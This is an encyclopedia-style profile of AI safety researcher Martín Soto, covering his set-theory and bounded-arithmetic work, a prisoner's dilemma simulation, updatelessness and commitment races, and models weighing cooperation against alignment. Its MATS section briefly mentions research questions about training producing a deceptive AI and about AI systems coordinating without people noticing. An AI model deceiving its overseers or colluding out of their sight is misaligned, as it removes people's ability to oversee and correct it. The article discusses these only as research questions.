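# Martín Soto: from mathematical logic to decision theory and language-model alignment research

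## Who is Martín Soto, and how did he come to AI safety from mathematics?

Martín Soto is a researcher in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. He trained in mathematics, physics and logic at the University of Barcelona and turned to AI safety in 2022. He first worked on theory, particularly decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. Later he took part in experiments on language models and joined the UK government's AI Security Institute.

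According to his CV, Soto studied for two bachelor's degrees from 2017 to 2022 and began a master's in pure and applied logic in 2022. From winter 2022 to spring 2023 he was a scholar at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He spent the summer of 2023 on a PIBBSS fellowship, researching decision theory with Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In October 2023 he became a research fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where he studied conflict involving AI. He later worked on language models with Owain Evans's research group. By April 2025 he was advising on safety protocols at the AI Security Institute, according to his contributor biography for a Singapore conference on AI (SCAI, *Martin Soto*, 2025).

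He expected to finish the master's in 2024, but it is unclear whether he finished. His forum profile, which lists posts up to August 2024, still describes him as a graduate student in mathematical logic, and the SCAI biography mentions no degree.

### Research in logic

In his mathematics thesis, *The real numbers in inner models of set theory*, Soto Quintanilla (2022) studied where the real numbers arise in smaller versions of the mathematical universe. (He signed both bachelor's theses with his two surnames.) The standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, guarantee that every set has a power set, the collection of all its subsets, but determine very little about how rich that collection is. Because a real number can be coded as a set of natural numbers, ZFC also leaves open how many real numbers there are. An inner model is a smaller universe inside the full one. It contains all the ordinals,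 the numbers that continue counting past infinity, and satisfies the basic axioms, but its power sets take a more definite form.

The smallest inner model is *L*, which Kurt Gödel devised. It grows in stages, one for each ordinal, and the stage after L_α adds only those sets that a formula can define over L_α. Some stages bring new real numbers and others bring none. An ordinal α is a "gap ordinal" when

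(L_{α+1} \ L_α) ∩ P(ω) = ∅,

where P(ω) is the collection of all sets of natural numbers. In words, the step from stage α to the next adds no real number. Every real in *L* has appeared by stage ω₁^L, the first ordinal that is uncountable within *L*, so all later stages are trivially gaps. The less obvious fact, which Soto took from a 1974 paper by the logicians W. Marek and M. Srebrny, is that long gaps also occur below that point, and arbitrarily far up.

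His proof begins at a stage well above ω₁^L, where there is a long stretch without new reals. He then takes a countable part of that stage that satisfies the same statements. A theorem called condensation shows that this part is a copy of some much earlier stage of *L*, so the stretch has a counterpart there. Soto wrote out detailed proofs of the 1974 results, generalised some of them to repeated power sets, and introduced the notion of a gap of infinite order.

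The second half of the thesis covers the drawbacks of this regularity. *L* has a simply definable ordering of its reals, which can be used to construct a set of reals that has no meaningful length. The results on gaps still hold in two larger models, built by adding objects called sharps. They need not hold in the smallest model with a measurable cardinal (a much stronger kind of infinity), because condensation fails there. Soto concluded that set theorists face a trade-off between models regular enough to analyse and models rich enough to match intuitions about the continuum.

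He wrote his master's thesis on bounded arithmetic under Albert Atserias. Theories of bounded arithmetic are deliberately weak. They restrict the use of induction so that what they can prove corresponds to what a computer could do with limited time or memory. Soto and Atserias also had a working paper on whether one such theory, V¹₂, can prove IP = PSPACE. This landmark theorem of computer science establishes that the problems one can verify by questioning an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover are exactly those one can solve with a modest amount of memory. Soto and Juan Aguilera wrote *Type-2 Feedback Computability* and submitted it to the journal *Computability*. In feedback computation, a machine can query, partway through its work, whether another machine of the same kind would ever halt. Type-2 computability concerns inputs that are themselves infinite objects, such as functions on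 the natural numbers.

Soto wrote on his research page that he would soon apply tools from computational complexity to the robustness of machine learning. This work otherwise has no connection to AI.

### A simulation of cooperation

The physics thesis is closer to his later work. *Network-Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Soto Quintanilla, 2022) simulates a population of players who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with their neighbours or betray them. If two players cooperate, each serves one year in prison, and if both betray, each serves three. If only one betrays, the betrayer goes free and the other serves five. In a single round, each player always does better by betraying, but they both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Repetition changes the incentives because a player who betrays now may lose others' cooperation later.

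The model has 1,000 players with four neighbours each. A player's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round with the same neighbour. At each step, the program randomly picks two neighbours to play. It also tracks how many more years each player has served than their neighbours have on average. When this difference exceeds 15, the player copies the strategy of the neighbour who is doing best. Because players only copy existing strategies, no new ones can appear.

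Soto began with equal shares of four well-known strategies. The table gives the chance of cooperating under each of them and under the strategy he derived later.

| Strategy | After both cooperated | After being betrayed | After betraying a cooperator | After both betrayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Traitor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pavlov | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
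| Emergent strategy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0 |

Traitors rose quickly to about 40% of the population by exploiting the cooperators and the Pavlov players. When they ran out of players to exploit, clusters of tit-for-tat players, who cooperate among themselves, overtook them. Once the traitors were almost gone, the few surviving Pavlov players recovered and ended up more numerous than tit for tat. Pavlov had an advantage because two Pavlov players return to cooperation from any starting point, whereas two former traitors who switch to tit for tat keep punishing each other indefinitely, at three years a round. Pavlov lost this advantage when Soto made players who changed strategy act as if the last round had been friendly.

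He then started the simulation with only random strategies and tracked the population's average strategy, which settled near the values in the last row of the table. When he introduced this "emergent" strategy as a minority among random ones, it spread further than any other he tried except pure betrayal. He expected pure betrayal to collapse in longer runs, as it had in the first experiment. Milder versions of tit for tat did worse than the strict one.

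The evidence does not establish Soto's view that the emergent strategy was close to an ideal all-round one. The strategy's four numbers are averages over the population, so it may be that no player actually used them. He also ran only three simulations for each setting and lacked the computing power to continue them until they settled. A player who follows the four numbers exactly never cooperates after a mutual betrayal. Two such players therefore soon lock into betrayal (by calculation, in fewer than three rounds on average) and from then on do no better than two traitors. The strategy's early success may have come more from harshness than from cooperation.

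### First steps in AI safety

In July 2022, after finishing both theses, Soto asked for career advice on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety. He had recently become convinced that the field was ethically urgent and was choosing between two ways into it: the master's in Barcelona and a three-year doctorate in mathematical logic in Vienna. The master's would leave him free to pursue a doctorate closer to AI, while the Vienna doctorate might bring more prestige but would keep him in pure mathematics.

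A commenter replied that the best option was probably not among the two Soto had listed, and that he should also consider computer science doctorates, internships, work outside academia, or a year learning part of the field. The commenter suggested summarising papers as a low-effort way to test his technical writing, and warned that AI research can do harm if it advances the technology faster than it advances safety. Soto answered that some of these routes were not feasible for him at the time, but others were new to him. He took the master's and began looking for a way into the field while studying.

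As part of that search, he spoke privately with more than 20 AI safety researchers and published their advice that September. He explained that existing guides were mostly for programmers and machine-learning engineers, and offered little to people from mathematics, theoretical computer science or philosophy who wanted to work on abstract questions. He reported both the advice the researchers had in common and the points on which they disagreed. His CV also lists an undated grant from AI Safety Support and the Long-Term Future Fund for independent AI safety research.

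In November 2022, Soto summarised and then criticised PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), a proposal by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy for building an AI that serves its user. He posted the summary on 12 November and the critique the next day, both in response to an application problem for a MATS group under Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar. Under Kosoy's proposal, the AI would first identify its "precursors", roughly the agents whose choices brought it into existence. It would then determine which of them is the user, infer from behaviour what that user wants, and act on it.

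In *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, Soto (2022) acknowledged that PreDCA was probably the most serious attempt so far at something like "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. But he objected that the plan depends entirely on one mathematical definition of agents and their preferences. An error in that definition, or a quirk of present-day civilisation that the AI mistook for a human value, could permanently affect the future.

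Soto made a more technical objection to the method for finding out which computations are running in the world. Suppose one program searches for a proof that a formal system is consistent, and another searches for a contradiction in it. If the first succeeds, the second cannot, so an AI that understands this can infer the second program's result from the first, even if nobody ever runs the second. Soto argued that the method therefore detects computations whose results the world contains information about, including some that never run. He also noted that the AI could only assign positive value to computations, so it would always want more of them, however bad they were.

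Soto's main worry was that the AI could be deceived by one of its own hypotheses. To learn about the world, the AI must consider an enormous number of possible explanations, and in some of them it lives in a simulation whose operator is its real "user". If it accepted one of these, it would serve someone imaginary. Soto doubted that any procedure could reliably remove them all.

Kosoy replied in the comments that she did not consider fixing the future by present preferences a meaningful concern, and that her plan no longer included some of the filtering Soto criticised. Soto pressed his point about programs with another example, in which the contradiction-seeker is a simulated room where a computer gives a person an electric shock if it finds a contradiction. He asked whether the AI would conclude that this person exists merely because the other program is running. Kosoy said it would not,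 because a real person involves many further computations and the method would find no trace of them. On deceptive hypotheses, she pointed to cryptography, where protocols withstand every attack of a given kind even though the possible attacks are innumerable. Soto accepted both answers. Kosoy also raised a harder case that still needed work, in which a simulation contains only a rough copy of the user.

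### MATS and the posts of July 2023

According to his CV, Soto analysed mathematically at MATS what safety guarantees one can give about the training of large language models, and examined the AI safety field's methods from the standpoint of philosophy of science. The CV lists no paper from the first project. The second led to two posts of 2 July 2023, "Quantitative cruxes in Alignment" and "Sources of evidence in Alignment". In their introduction, *Quantitative cruxes and evidence in Alignment* (2023), Soto says he wrote them in his last two weeks on the programme and thanks Hebbar, among others, for discussions.

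A crux is a question that a disagreement depends on. Soto assumed that researchers often misunderstand each other because they have different unstated estimates of the same quantity. Many arguments show that an AI catastrophe is possible, but researchers also need some idea of how likely it is to decide what to work on. He therefore tried to replace vague questions with ones that an experiment could settle, at least in principle.

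One of the vague questions is how easily training might produce a deceptive AI. Soto broke it into parts. The first was the size of the smallest neural network that could do everything on a fixed list of tasks, including passing an hour-long Turing test against a determined examiner and getting a satellite into orbit starting from $100 and an internet connection. The next was how much larger than this minimum a network must be before ordinary training will find such a solution. It may need to be larger because a very compact solution may be so fragile that training never reaches it. He drew up similar questions about the abilities an AI needs for advanced technical work, how much misalignment society could tolerate, and whether AI systems in different companies might coordinate without people noticing.

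The second post discusses possible sources of answers. Soto considered experiments on current systems the best test of researchers' intuitions, though future systems may behave differently. Other sources are mathematical results about training and analogies with evolution. Some researchers also imagine a training run in detail and ask what could go wrong at each step. Soto was wary of informal argument, the most common source. When there are several arguments for danger and few against it, people tend to side with the larger group, but those arguments may all depend on the same false assumption.

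The posts contain far more questions than estimates, and Soto acknowledged their limits. He had concentrated on training and on the outlook of MIRI, whose claims he found hardest to trace to evidence, and he had not worked out which questions were worth the effort of answering. He also doubted that many large strategic decisions would change if the probability of a given disaster moved anywhere between 20% and 80%. He thought better estimates would matter more for choosing between individual research projects.

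## What did he argue about updatelessness?

In the summer of 2023, during his PIBBSS fellowship, Soto turned from general questions about AI safety to a problem in decision theory. He worked with Abram Demski on whether an agent can learn from new information and still keep to the plan it would have made beforehand. In February 2024, by then a research fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, he argued on LessWrong that no agent can have the full benefit of both.

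### The report with Demski

PIBBSS, a research initiative that brings people from fields such as neuroscience and evolutionary theory into AI safety, ended its 2023 fellowship with an online symposium. It scheduled a talk by Soto, "Constructing Logically Updateless Decision Theory", for 22 September (PIBBSS, 2023). He also wrote a technical report, "Logically Updateless Decision-Making", with Demski and Alex Appel.

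An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best from its prior, the beliefs it held before taking in new information, even after it learns which situation it is in. Logical updatelessness extends this to facts that the agent learns by reasoning or computing, such as a distant digit of pi. Soto and Demski used logical inductors to model an agent that learns such facts gradually. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) had introduced logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign a probability to every statement in a formal language and refine the probabilities over time. In the language of arithmetic, these statements include open conjectures and claims about the results of long computations or the algorithm's own probabilities.

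In *Retrospective*, the fellowship's organisers, Nora and Dusan (2024), described the project as a search for an algorithm with some loosely defined properties, and a study of which of those properties conflict. One desired property was "tiling". An agent that tiles has no need to bind its later self, because it would act the same way whether or not it could. The project produced an algorithm that had many of the properties but lacked some important ones. Soto later wrote that the framework left a "free parameter", the choice of what exactly to update on.

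### Counterfactual mugging

Soto introduced the subject to lay readers with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, you may pay $100, and you get nothing in return. If it lands tails, the other person works out whether you would have paid after heads, and gives you $1,000 if so. Before the toss, the two policies have these expected values:

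Pay: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450

Refuse: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

Anyone who could bind themselves before the toss should therefore promise to pay. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that updates gives the tails world a probability of zero. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing $0, so it refuses. The two best-known decision theories, causal and evidential, both give this result. An updateless agent keeps using its prior, which gives the two worlds equal weight, so it pays even without a promise.

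The other person does not have to predict perfectly, but paying is better only if the prediction is right more than 55% of the time. If it is right with probability *q*, paying is worth 500*q* − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 500(1 − *q*). Soto wrote that any prediction better than chance is enough, which is not quite true with the amounts he used. A larger prize would bring the threshold closer to chance.

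Soto called the updating agent "dynamically unstable" because it wants to commit to paying beforehand, but refuses to pay if it hasn't committed. A commenter who knew the academic literature objected that an agent can refuse without being inconsistent. A "sophisticated" chooser foresees that it will refuse after heads, so it never plans to pay and never breaks a plan. Soto accepted that his usage might differ from the academic one, and said he meant that an agent is stable if it gains nothing from being able to commit. The commenter replied that this sounded like assuming the conclusion, and asked why instability in that sense should count against a theory.

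The same game can be played with a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose the payment depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd, and neither side has computed the digit or chosen it to gain an advantage. Under a prior that gives each answer 50%, the policy of paying is again worth $450. An agent that computes the digit first and acts on the result will refuse to pay if it is on the losing side. Soto concluded that such an agent has a reason to avoid learning the digit, although knowing it might be useful elsewhere. A standard result in decision theory is that information helps an agent achieve its goals in many circumstances. Soto described a trade-off between this benefit of learning and the strategic benefit of not letting what one learns change one's actions.

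### The argument from Chicken

Few agents ever face a counterfactual mugging, but Soto thought that bargaining often has the same structure. His example was Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to be aggressive or give way, and both do worst if neither gives way. He gave no payoffs, but the ones below illustrate his argument. Each cell lists the first player's payoff first.

| | Second player gives way | Second player is aggressive |
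|---|---|---|
| **First player gives way** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **First player is aggressive** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A cautious player could wait to see what the other does and be aggressive only if the other gives way. This always avoids a clash. But if the other player learns of this strategy, it will be aggressive, knowing that the cautious player will back down. The cautious player then gets −1. Because its action depends on the other's move, the other player can control what it does. If it had committed to aggression in advance, it might have frightened the other into giving way.

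A player can become exploitable by watching the other player, but also by working out what the other is likely to do or just thinking about the game's incentives, since these also provide information about the other's strategy. A player may therefore decide to commit at once, before thinking any further. This leads to a commitment race, in which each side tries to commit first so that the other must give way. Demski had described two updateless agents in this position as racing to make "the most uninformed decision".

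Suppose each player is 95% sure that the other will give way on seeing a commitment to aggression, and believes that the other will exploit any player who waits. Committing then has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45, compared with −1 for waiting, and it looks better whenever the probability is above about 82%. So both players commit, and each gets −10. Both calculated correctly, but their priors about each other were wrong, and they committed before they could find out.

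Soto argued that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on all the information, the other player can exploit the dependence; otherwise, the agent is just being updateless. He also saw no general solution in functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of a computation that other agents may also be running or simulating. The agent still needs a prior about how its computation affects others, and a bad prior can still lead it into a race.

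An agent could escape the trade-off if it could foresee exactly when a fact would matter. If the only use for the digit of pi were a question in a television quiz, the agent could commit to computing it for the quiz and then forgetting it. In practice, agents do not know which situations they will face or which facts they might learn, so they must judge from their current beliefs which information is safe to act on. Soto's central claim was that there is no rule for making this judgement independently of those beliefs. Agents with different priors will make different commitments, which may conflict.

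He did not think greater intelligence would necessarily help. A superintelligent agent would understand bargaining far better than people do, but so would the agents it bargained with. He also thought it unclear whether competition would favour updateless agents or agents that update. Updateless agents bet heavily on their priors, and Soto compared them to gamblers who maximise their expected winnings and go broke sooner than more careful bettors. Agents that update avoid clashes, but others might exploit them until they have few resources left.

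Soto doubted that most superintelligences would settle on the same high level of updatelessness and coordinate easily. He thought this was certainly not "very likely", meaning above 80%, and put the probability below 50%. He thought strong updateless commitments were more likely to complicate bargaining than to solve it. But he allowed that people might notice a young AI system about to make a naive commitment and first teach it something useful, such as the idea of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no party worse off.

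### The exchange with Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied that he did not recognise updatelessness in this description. In his view, an updateless agent learns whatever it can and then responds as its past self would have wanted in that situation, so it never needs to remain ignorant. Information can harm such an agent only if another agent makes itself worse off to punish it for knowing something.

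Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn freely and can plan in advance to make an action depend on what it learns. He admitted that he had caricatured such agents, perhaps unfairly, as scared of information to make the post accessible, and he told another commenter that he might have stressed the correct version more. But he maintained that his argument did not depend on the caricature, because an agent must still use its prior to decide whether an action should depend on a piece of information.

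The concession changes the example of pi, because an agent that has foreseen the bet can compute the digit, use it everywhere else and still pay. The trade-off remains only where the agent has not foreseen how others might exploit its response. Such cases are common in bargaining, but they don't give the agent a general reason to avoid learning.

The larger disagreement was about whether superintelligent agents would coordinate well. Soto took Yudkowsky to believe that they would be clever enough to reach outcomes that no party could improve on without making another worse off. He answered that intelligence does not make every task easier. A smarter player finds it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself. Smarter agents would find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to cheat, and the conclusion that cooperation would improve faster requires a further assumption.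 He said he had read no convincing argument for that assumption and asked Yudkowsky to point him to one. The Go analogy is imperfect because Go has a winner and a loser, whereas both players in Chicken want to avoid a clash. It does apply to the part of bargaining where one side's gain is the other's loss.

Another commenter proposed a policy that would remove the reward for committing first. An agent that finds the other player has committed to aggression could respond with aggression just often enough to make the other regret it. With the payoffs above, a probability slightly over one in eleven is enough, because the aggressor then expects less than the 0 it would get if both gave way. Soto shared the intuition but asked why the other player should accept this agent's idea of a fair outcome, when it might instead commit to punishing agents whose idea of fairness is too far from its own.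 He thought such policies could work well among the agents that actually exist, even if none works for every possible prior. The commenter found this distinction helpful, and the two largely agreed by the end.

### Updating on computations but not on observations

A commenter proposed instead that an agent should update on anything it works out by thinking, but not on what it observes. Such an agent would pay in the ordinary counterfactual mugging and never have a reason to stop thinking, so commitment races should end. It would lose in the version with the digit of pi, but the commenter doubted that such cases were common. The commenter had read the report with Demski and saw the appeal of treating logical and empirical uncertainty alike, but was "horrified by the mess" that logical updatelessness creates.

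Soto replied that there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of information, and cited the philosopher W. V. Quine. The commenter did not see the difficulty, arguing that given a prior over possible universes and a channel for observations, anything the agent calculates internally counts as computation. This answer seems sufficient for designing a single agent, and Soto was willing to set the point aside.

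His other reply was stronger. Even if every agent drew the line in the same place, some might see an advantage in exploiting those that update on their own reasoning. In Chicken, an agent that works out by reasoning alone that its opponent is committed to aggression will give way. Soto thought all superintelligences might refrain from such exploitation, but he did not consider this very probable, because they might make commitments before their beliefs converged. He did think it highly probable that almost all deliberation is mostly safe.

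The commenter was willing to accept some losses in exchange for a simpler theory, and asked for a realistic case of bargaining in which logical updatelessness helps. Soto's examples seemed to the commenter to show only that it can lead to terrible decisions. Soto did not give such a case in the thread, replying that he was short of time and suggesting that they continue in person. The proposal therefore remains a reasonable compromise, since an agent that follows it can be bullied but does not rush into a clash by refusing to think.

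### Open-minded updatelessness

Soto's colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk had tried to improve updatelessness. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin considered agents that are unaware of some possibilities, such as a player who discovers a rule halfway through a board game. These agents have no probability to update for a possibility they never conceived of. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the plan that looks best from that prior.

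Their example is a version of Chicken in which one player, the predictor, moves first and foresees exactly how the other, Alice, will respond. A normal predictor gives way if it foresees that Alice would answer aggression with aggression. A "crazy" predictor is aggressive whatever she does. Alice has not yet considered crazy predictors, so she plans always to be aggressive. If she then sees the predictor being aggressive, she realizes it might be crazy and revises her prior. With the payoffs above, always being aggressive has an expected payoff of 1 − 11*p*, where *p* is the revised prior probability that the predictor is crazy. Giving way to aggression has an expected payoff of −1, so Alice should give way if *p* is above 2/11, or about 18%.

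A normal predictor can exploit this by being aggressive on purpose, if it foresees that its aggression will make Alice think of crazy predictors and give way. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin acknowledged the problem and defined a second version that cannot be exploited this way. They preferred the first version because they reasoned that Alice would have made the same choice had she been aware of crazy predictors from the start. The person who first described commitment races objected in the comments that agents could still race to influence one another with threats that change what others are aware of.

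That objection supports Soto's assessment. He had commented on a draft of the proposal, and he thought it explored which partial commitments look good given current knowledge of game theory, without removing the trade-off. He also noted that others disagreed. One defender replied that if an agent has specific reasons to think open-mindedness will harm it, the theory can itself recommend a firmer commitment. Without such reasons, the defender argued, expecting harm would be arbitrary, and the agent should remain open-minded. This is a good defence of open-mindedness as a standard for choosing, but Soto's claim was about whether agents who follow that standard will avoid clashes, and the reply does not show that they will.

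Demski kept working on updateless theories. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argued for the open-minded approach to updateless decision theory (UDT) and credited conversations with Soto. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched conditions under which several versions of updateless agents would tile. In a later essay, *coherent care*, Demski still argued that updateless agents do better on average across a broad class of problems. But he considered it a real drawback that someone must supply the prior and decide, for example, which mathematical truths it should already contain. This is close to the free parameter that Soto had identified, although Demski did not see it as a reason to abandon the theory.

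### The lattice of partial updatelessness

If complete updatelessness is too rigid and complete updating too easy to exploit, agents need something in between. In a short note on how real agents behave, Soto suggested a small, slow-learning process that sets policies for a larger, faster one. The larger process might pay in counterfactual muggings for a long time, until the smaller one revised the policy. He adapted the idea from Demski's earlier post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, in which a logical inductor that has run only briefly chooses how to use the results of one that runs longer. Soto believed that any problem this approach leaves unsolved is unsolvable in principle.

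On 10 February 2024, two days after his main post, he published a formal description of the options between complete updating and complete updatelessness. By his definition, an agent updates on a piece of information if at least some of its actions would have been different had the information been different. A commitment is a set of pieces of information that the agent will not update on. With three pieces, *p*, *q* and *r*, there are eight possible commitments, ranging from the empty set (complete updating) to {*p*, *q*, *r*} (complete updatelessness).

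Soto ordered the commitments by inclusion. An agent that ignores only *p* updates more than one that ignores both *p* and *q*. But an agent that ignores only *p* cannot be ranked against one that ignores only *q*, because each acts on something the other ignores. Mathematicians call this kind of structure a lattice. Two agents can be partly updateless in incompatible ways, so agents do not all lie on a single scale from less to more updateless.

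This definition of updatelessness differs from the usual one. A commenter asked whether total updatelessness would mean always taking the same action. Under this definition, it does mean following a fixed course of action that no new information can alter. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Soto had used the usual sense, in which an updateless agent can plan from the start to press a red button if it sees a red light. The lattice would classify that agent as updating on the light. The lattice therefore orders the policies an agent might choose, and an agent that is updateless in the usual sense could choose any of them.

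With infinitely many pieces of information, there are uncountably many sets of them but only countably many programs, so no agent could carry out most of the commitments. An agent can only carry out those that have a finite description. It might list a few facts to ignore, or a few to act on while ignoring everything else. Otherwise it needs a program that sorts information as it arrives. A simple program might reject any statement that contains a certain word, while a complex one might run a copy of the agent's own reasoning on each statement. A complex program may judge better, but it is harder to predict, and the copy may already react to information that the agent was trying not to be influenced by.

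The agent also does not yet know everything it could learn or everything a given program would reject. It can examine a program further before adopting it, but doing so is a form of learning and carries the same risk. Soto considered several refinements of the formalism, including one for vague hunches about subjects the agent has not yet explored. He doubted that they would help anyone decide what to update on, and thought it more useful to ask which particular kinds of information are safe.

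## What did he work on at the Center on Long-Term Risk?

On his pages, Soto describes his job at the Center on Long-Term Risk as mathematical modelling of conflict and cooperation, although he also wrote his posts on updatelessness while he was there. On his CV, he said he was modelling what happens when many AI systems operate in the real world at once, and studying how to prevent damaging conflicts that AI makes possible.

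### The Center and its programme

The Center, a British charity founded in 2013, aims to reduce s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In a review of 2023, its executive director, Jesse Clifton, wrote that its research was mainly about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems. Such a conflict could be worse than human extinction, for instance if one system carried out a threat to cause suffering. Clifton thought that even if people fail to fully align an AI, they may still be able to make it less spiteful or less prone to conflict.

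In 2023, the Center's researchers tried to explain how commitment races could lead to conflict and when safe Pareto improvements could prevent it. Most of this work was not public. They also studied surrogate goals, which are harmless goals added to an AI's real ones so that anyone who wants to threaten the AI will target the harmless goals instead. Other researchers there tested how language models cooperate, and helped develop a variant of the game Diplomacy for that purpose. For 2024, Clifton planned a manual to help overseers of advanced AI keep their systems from locking in catastrophic bargaining policies.

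Soto's CV lists him as a research fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk from October 2023, but the Center's *Team* page lists him only as a summer research fellow for that year. The Center's *Summer Research Fellowship 2023* was an eight-week programme in which each fellow worked on a project with a mentor. Soto spent that summer at PIBBSS, so he may have started the Center's fellowship late. Exactly when he left the Center is unclear, but the SCAI biography of 26 April 2025 describes his work there as over.

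### Is cooperation worth as much as alignment?

The Center's focus on conflict raises the question of whether an extra hour of work does more good by making AI cooperative or by giving it the right values. For the summer fellowship, Soto worked on a model for estimating this. He presented it in *Comparing alignment to other AGI interventions*, which he posted in two parts on 20 and 21 March 2024. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) Most of the first part replicates an unpublished model by Hjalmar Wijk and Tristan Cook, who had both been at the Center.

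Soto's CV also lists a working paper with Cook, "The marginal impact of cooperation-inducing interventions". The posts are probably a short public version of the same project, since they address the same question and Soto mentioned having longer, less polished versions.

The model describes a world with several powerful agents, such as rival AI systems on Earth or AI systems from different planets. Each agent either shares our values or does not, and is either cooperative or not. The expected value of the future is

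U = b × U_best + (1 − b) × U_worst

U_best is the value if bargaining goes as well as possible for agents with our values, and U_worst is the value if it goes as badly as possible. The number *b* is roughly the share of interactions that end in at least a minimally cooperative settlement.

People can influence only one of the agents. They can make it more likely to share our values, more likely to cooperate if it shares them, or more likely to cooperate if it does not. The value of a little extra effort, *a*, is

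dU/da = (U_best − U_worst) × db/da + b × dU_best/da + (1 − b) × dU_worst/da

The first term is the gain from better bargaining. The other two are the gain from having more agents with our values, whether bargaining goes well or badly. Soto assumed that cooperation has no value in itself, so only the first term applies to work on cooperation. If that work is aimed at a misaligned agent, its effect on bargaining is

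db/da = db/dc × s(1 − p)/(1 − f) × dq/da

Here *c* is the share of misaligned agents that cooperate, and *f* is the share of all agents that have our values. The influenced agent represents a share *s* of all agents, weighted by resources. It has our values with probability *p*, and if it is misaligned, it cooperates with probability *q*.

Soto left readers to enter their own estimates in an online tool, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the influenced agent represents 10% of the total and has a 30% chance of sharing our values. Every agent has a 50% chance of being cooperative, agents are equally likely to deal with any other agent, and *b* is the share of agents that cooperate. U_best is 100 units higher than U_worst. Going from a world where no agent shares our values to one where all do would add 50 units to both U_best and U_worst. If a unit of effort raises any one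 of the three probabilities by one percentage point, the gains are as follows.

| Aim of the work | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent our values | 50 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Make it cooperative if it has our values | 100 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Make it cooperative if it does not | 100 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.07 |

In this case, the best investment is to make a misaligned agent cooperative. But if shared values were worth more than 70 units instead of 50, alignment would be the better investment. The share *f* has no effect on the result. Soto pointed out that *f* cancels out whenever agents deal with each other regardless of their values, and that the advice is then to work on the cooperativeness of whichever kind of system is more likely to arise.

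He did not think the model could settle the question. He had little basis for estimating U_best, U_worst and *b*, which depend on one's ethics and on how often agents will punish each other. Agents might also deal mostly with others like themselves. The size of a coalition may matter too, since raising the share of agents with our values from 50% to 95% might make the world more stable, while raising it from 0% to 1% might make it less stable. The model does not account for how coalitions form. Soto also assumed that each hour of work brings the same return, although some technical projects achieve nothing until they are nearly complete. A commenter complained that the introduction barely indicated which interventions he meant. Soto had deliberately left "cooperative" undefined, so users must decide what it means before they can estimate how easily anyone could bring it about.

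In the second part of *Comparing alignment to other AGI interventions*, he added the possibility that our choices are evidence about what distant civilisations do. If they reason as we do and we work on cooperation, they probably do too. This idea is called evidential cooperation in large worlds. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats it as a bargaining problem between agents who are unsure of each other's values and circumstances.

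Soto measured the link by how much more likely another civilisation is to take an action if ours takes it. When few agents share our values, his formula for making misaligned agents cooperative gives an evidential effect about as large as the direct one once this increase in probability equals *s*, our AI's share of the total. If that share is a thousandth, an increase of only 0.1 percentage points is enough to double the effect. But his starting estimates already assumed that other civilisations divide their efforts among the kinds of work, so evidence that they do more of one is also evidence that they do less of the others. As a rough correction, he counted each unit of evidence for one kind of work as minus half a unit for each of the other two.

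Small correlations often changed which intervention came out ahead, though they dominated the results less than he had expected. Soto warned that this part was more speculative, because our choices may depend on accidents of history and be weak evidence of what others choose. He also built more complex models that included trade, escalation and agents running out of resources. Strong opinions about some inputs, such as a MIRI-like view of how values form, could change the results drastically. He found that work on cooperation was competitive with work on alignment under even moderately wide uncertainty, but he did not include the details readers would need to check this.

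### Disagreement about evidential correlations

Earlier that month, Soto had argued that agents may not be able to rely on evidential correlations. An evidential correlation is the degree to which one agent's choice is evidence about what another will choose. An agent that follows evidential decision theory takes this evidence into account when it decides.

His example was a prisoner's dilemma between two programs, Alice and Bob, who can read each other's code but cannot easily work out what it will do. If Alice notices that the two programs are similar, she may conclude that they will probably make the same choice. With the prison terms from Soto's physics thesis, suppose she thinks Bob will cooperate with probability 0.9 if she cooperates and 0.3 if she betrays him. Her expected sentences are:

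Cooperate: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 years

Betray: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 years

So she cooperates. If she had put the probabilities at 0.7 and 0.6, she would have expected 2.2 years for cooperating and 1.2 for betraying, and would have betrayed him.

Alice can test only one of her two estimates. If she cooperates, she never learns what Bob would have done if she had betrayed him. The answers to some questions about the physical world, such as what would have followed if a quantum coin had landed the other way, can in principle be calculated. But Alice's choice is the output of a fixed program, so one of her two options is mathematically impossible, though she does not yet know which. Soto compared asking what would follow from that option to asking whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be true if the second digit of pi were 9.

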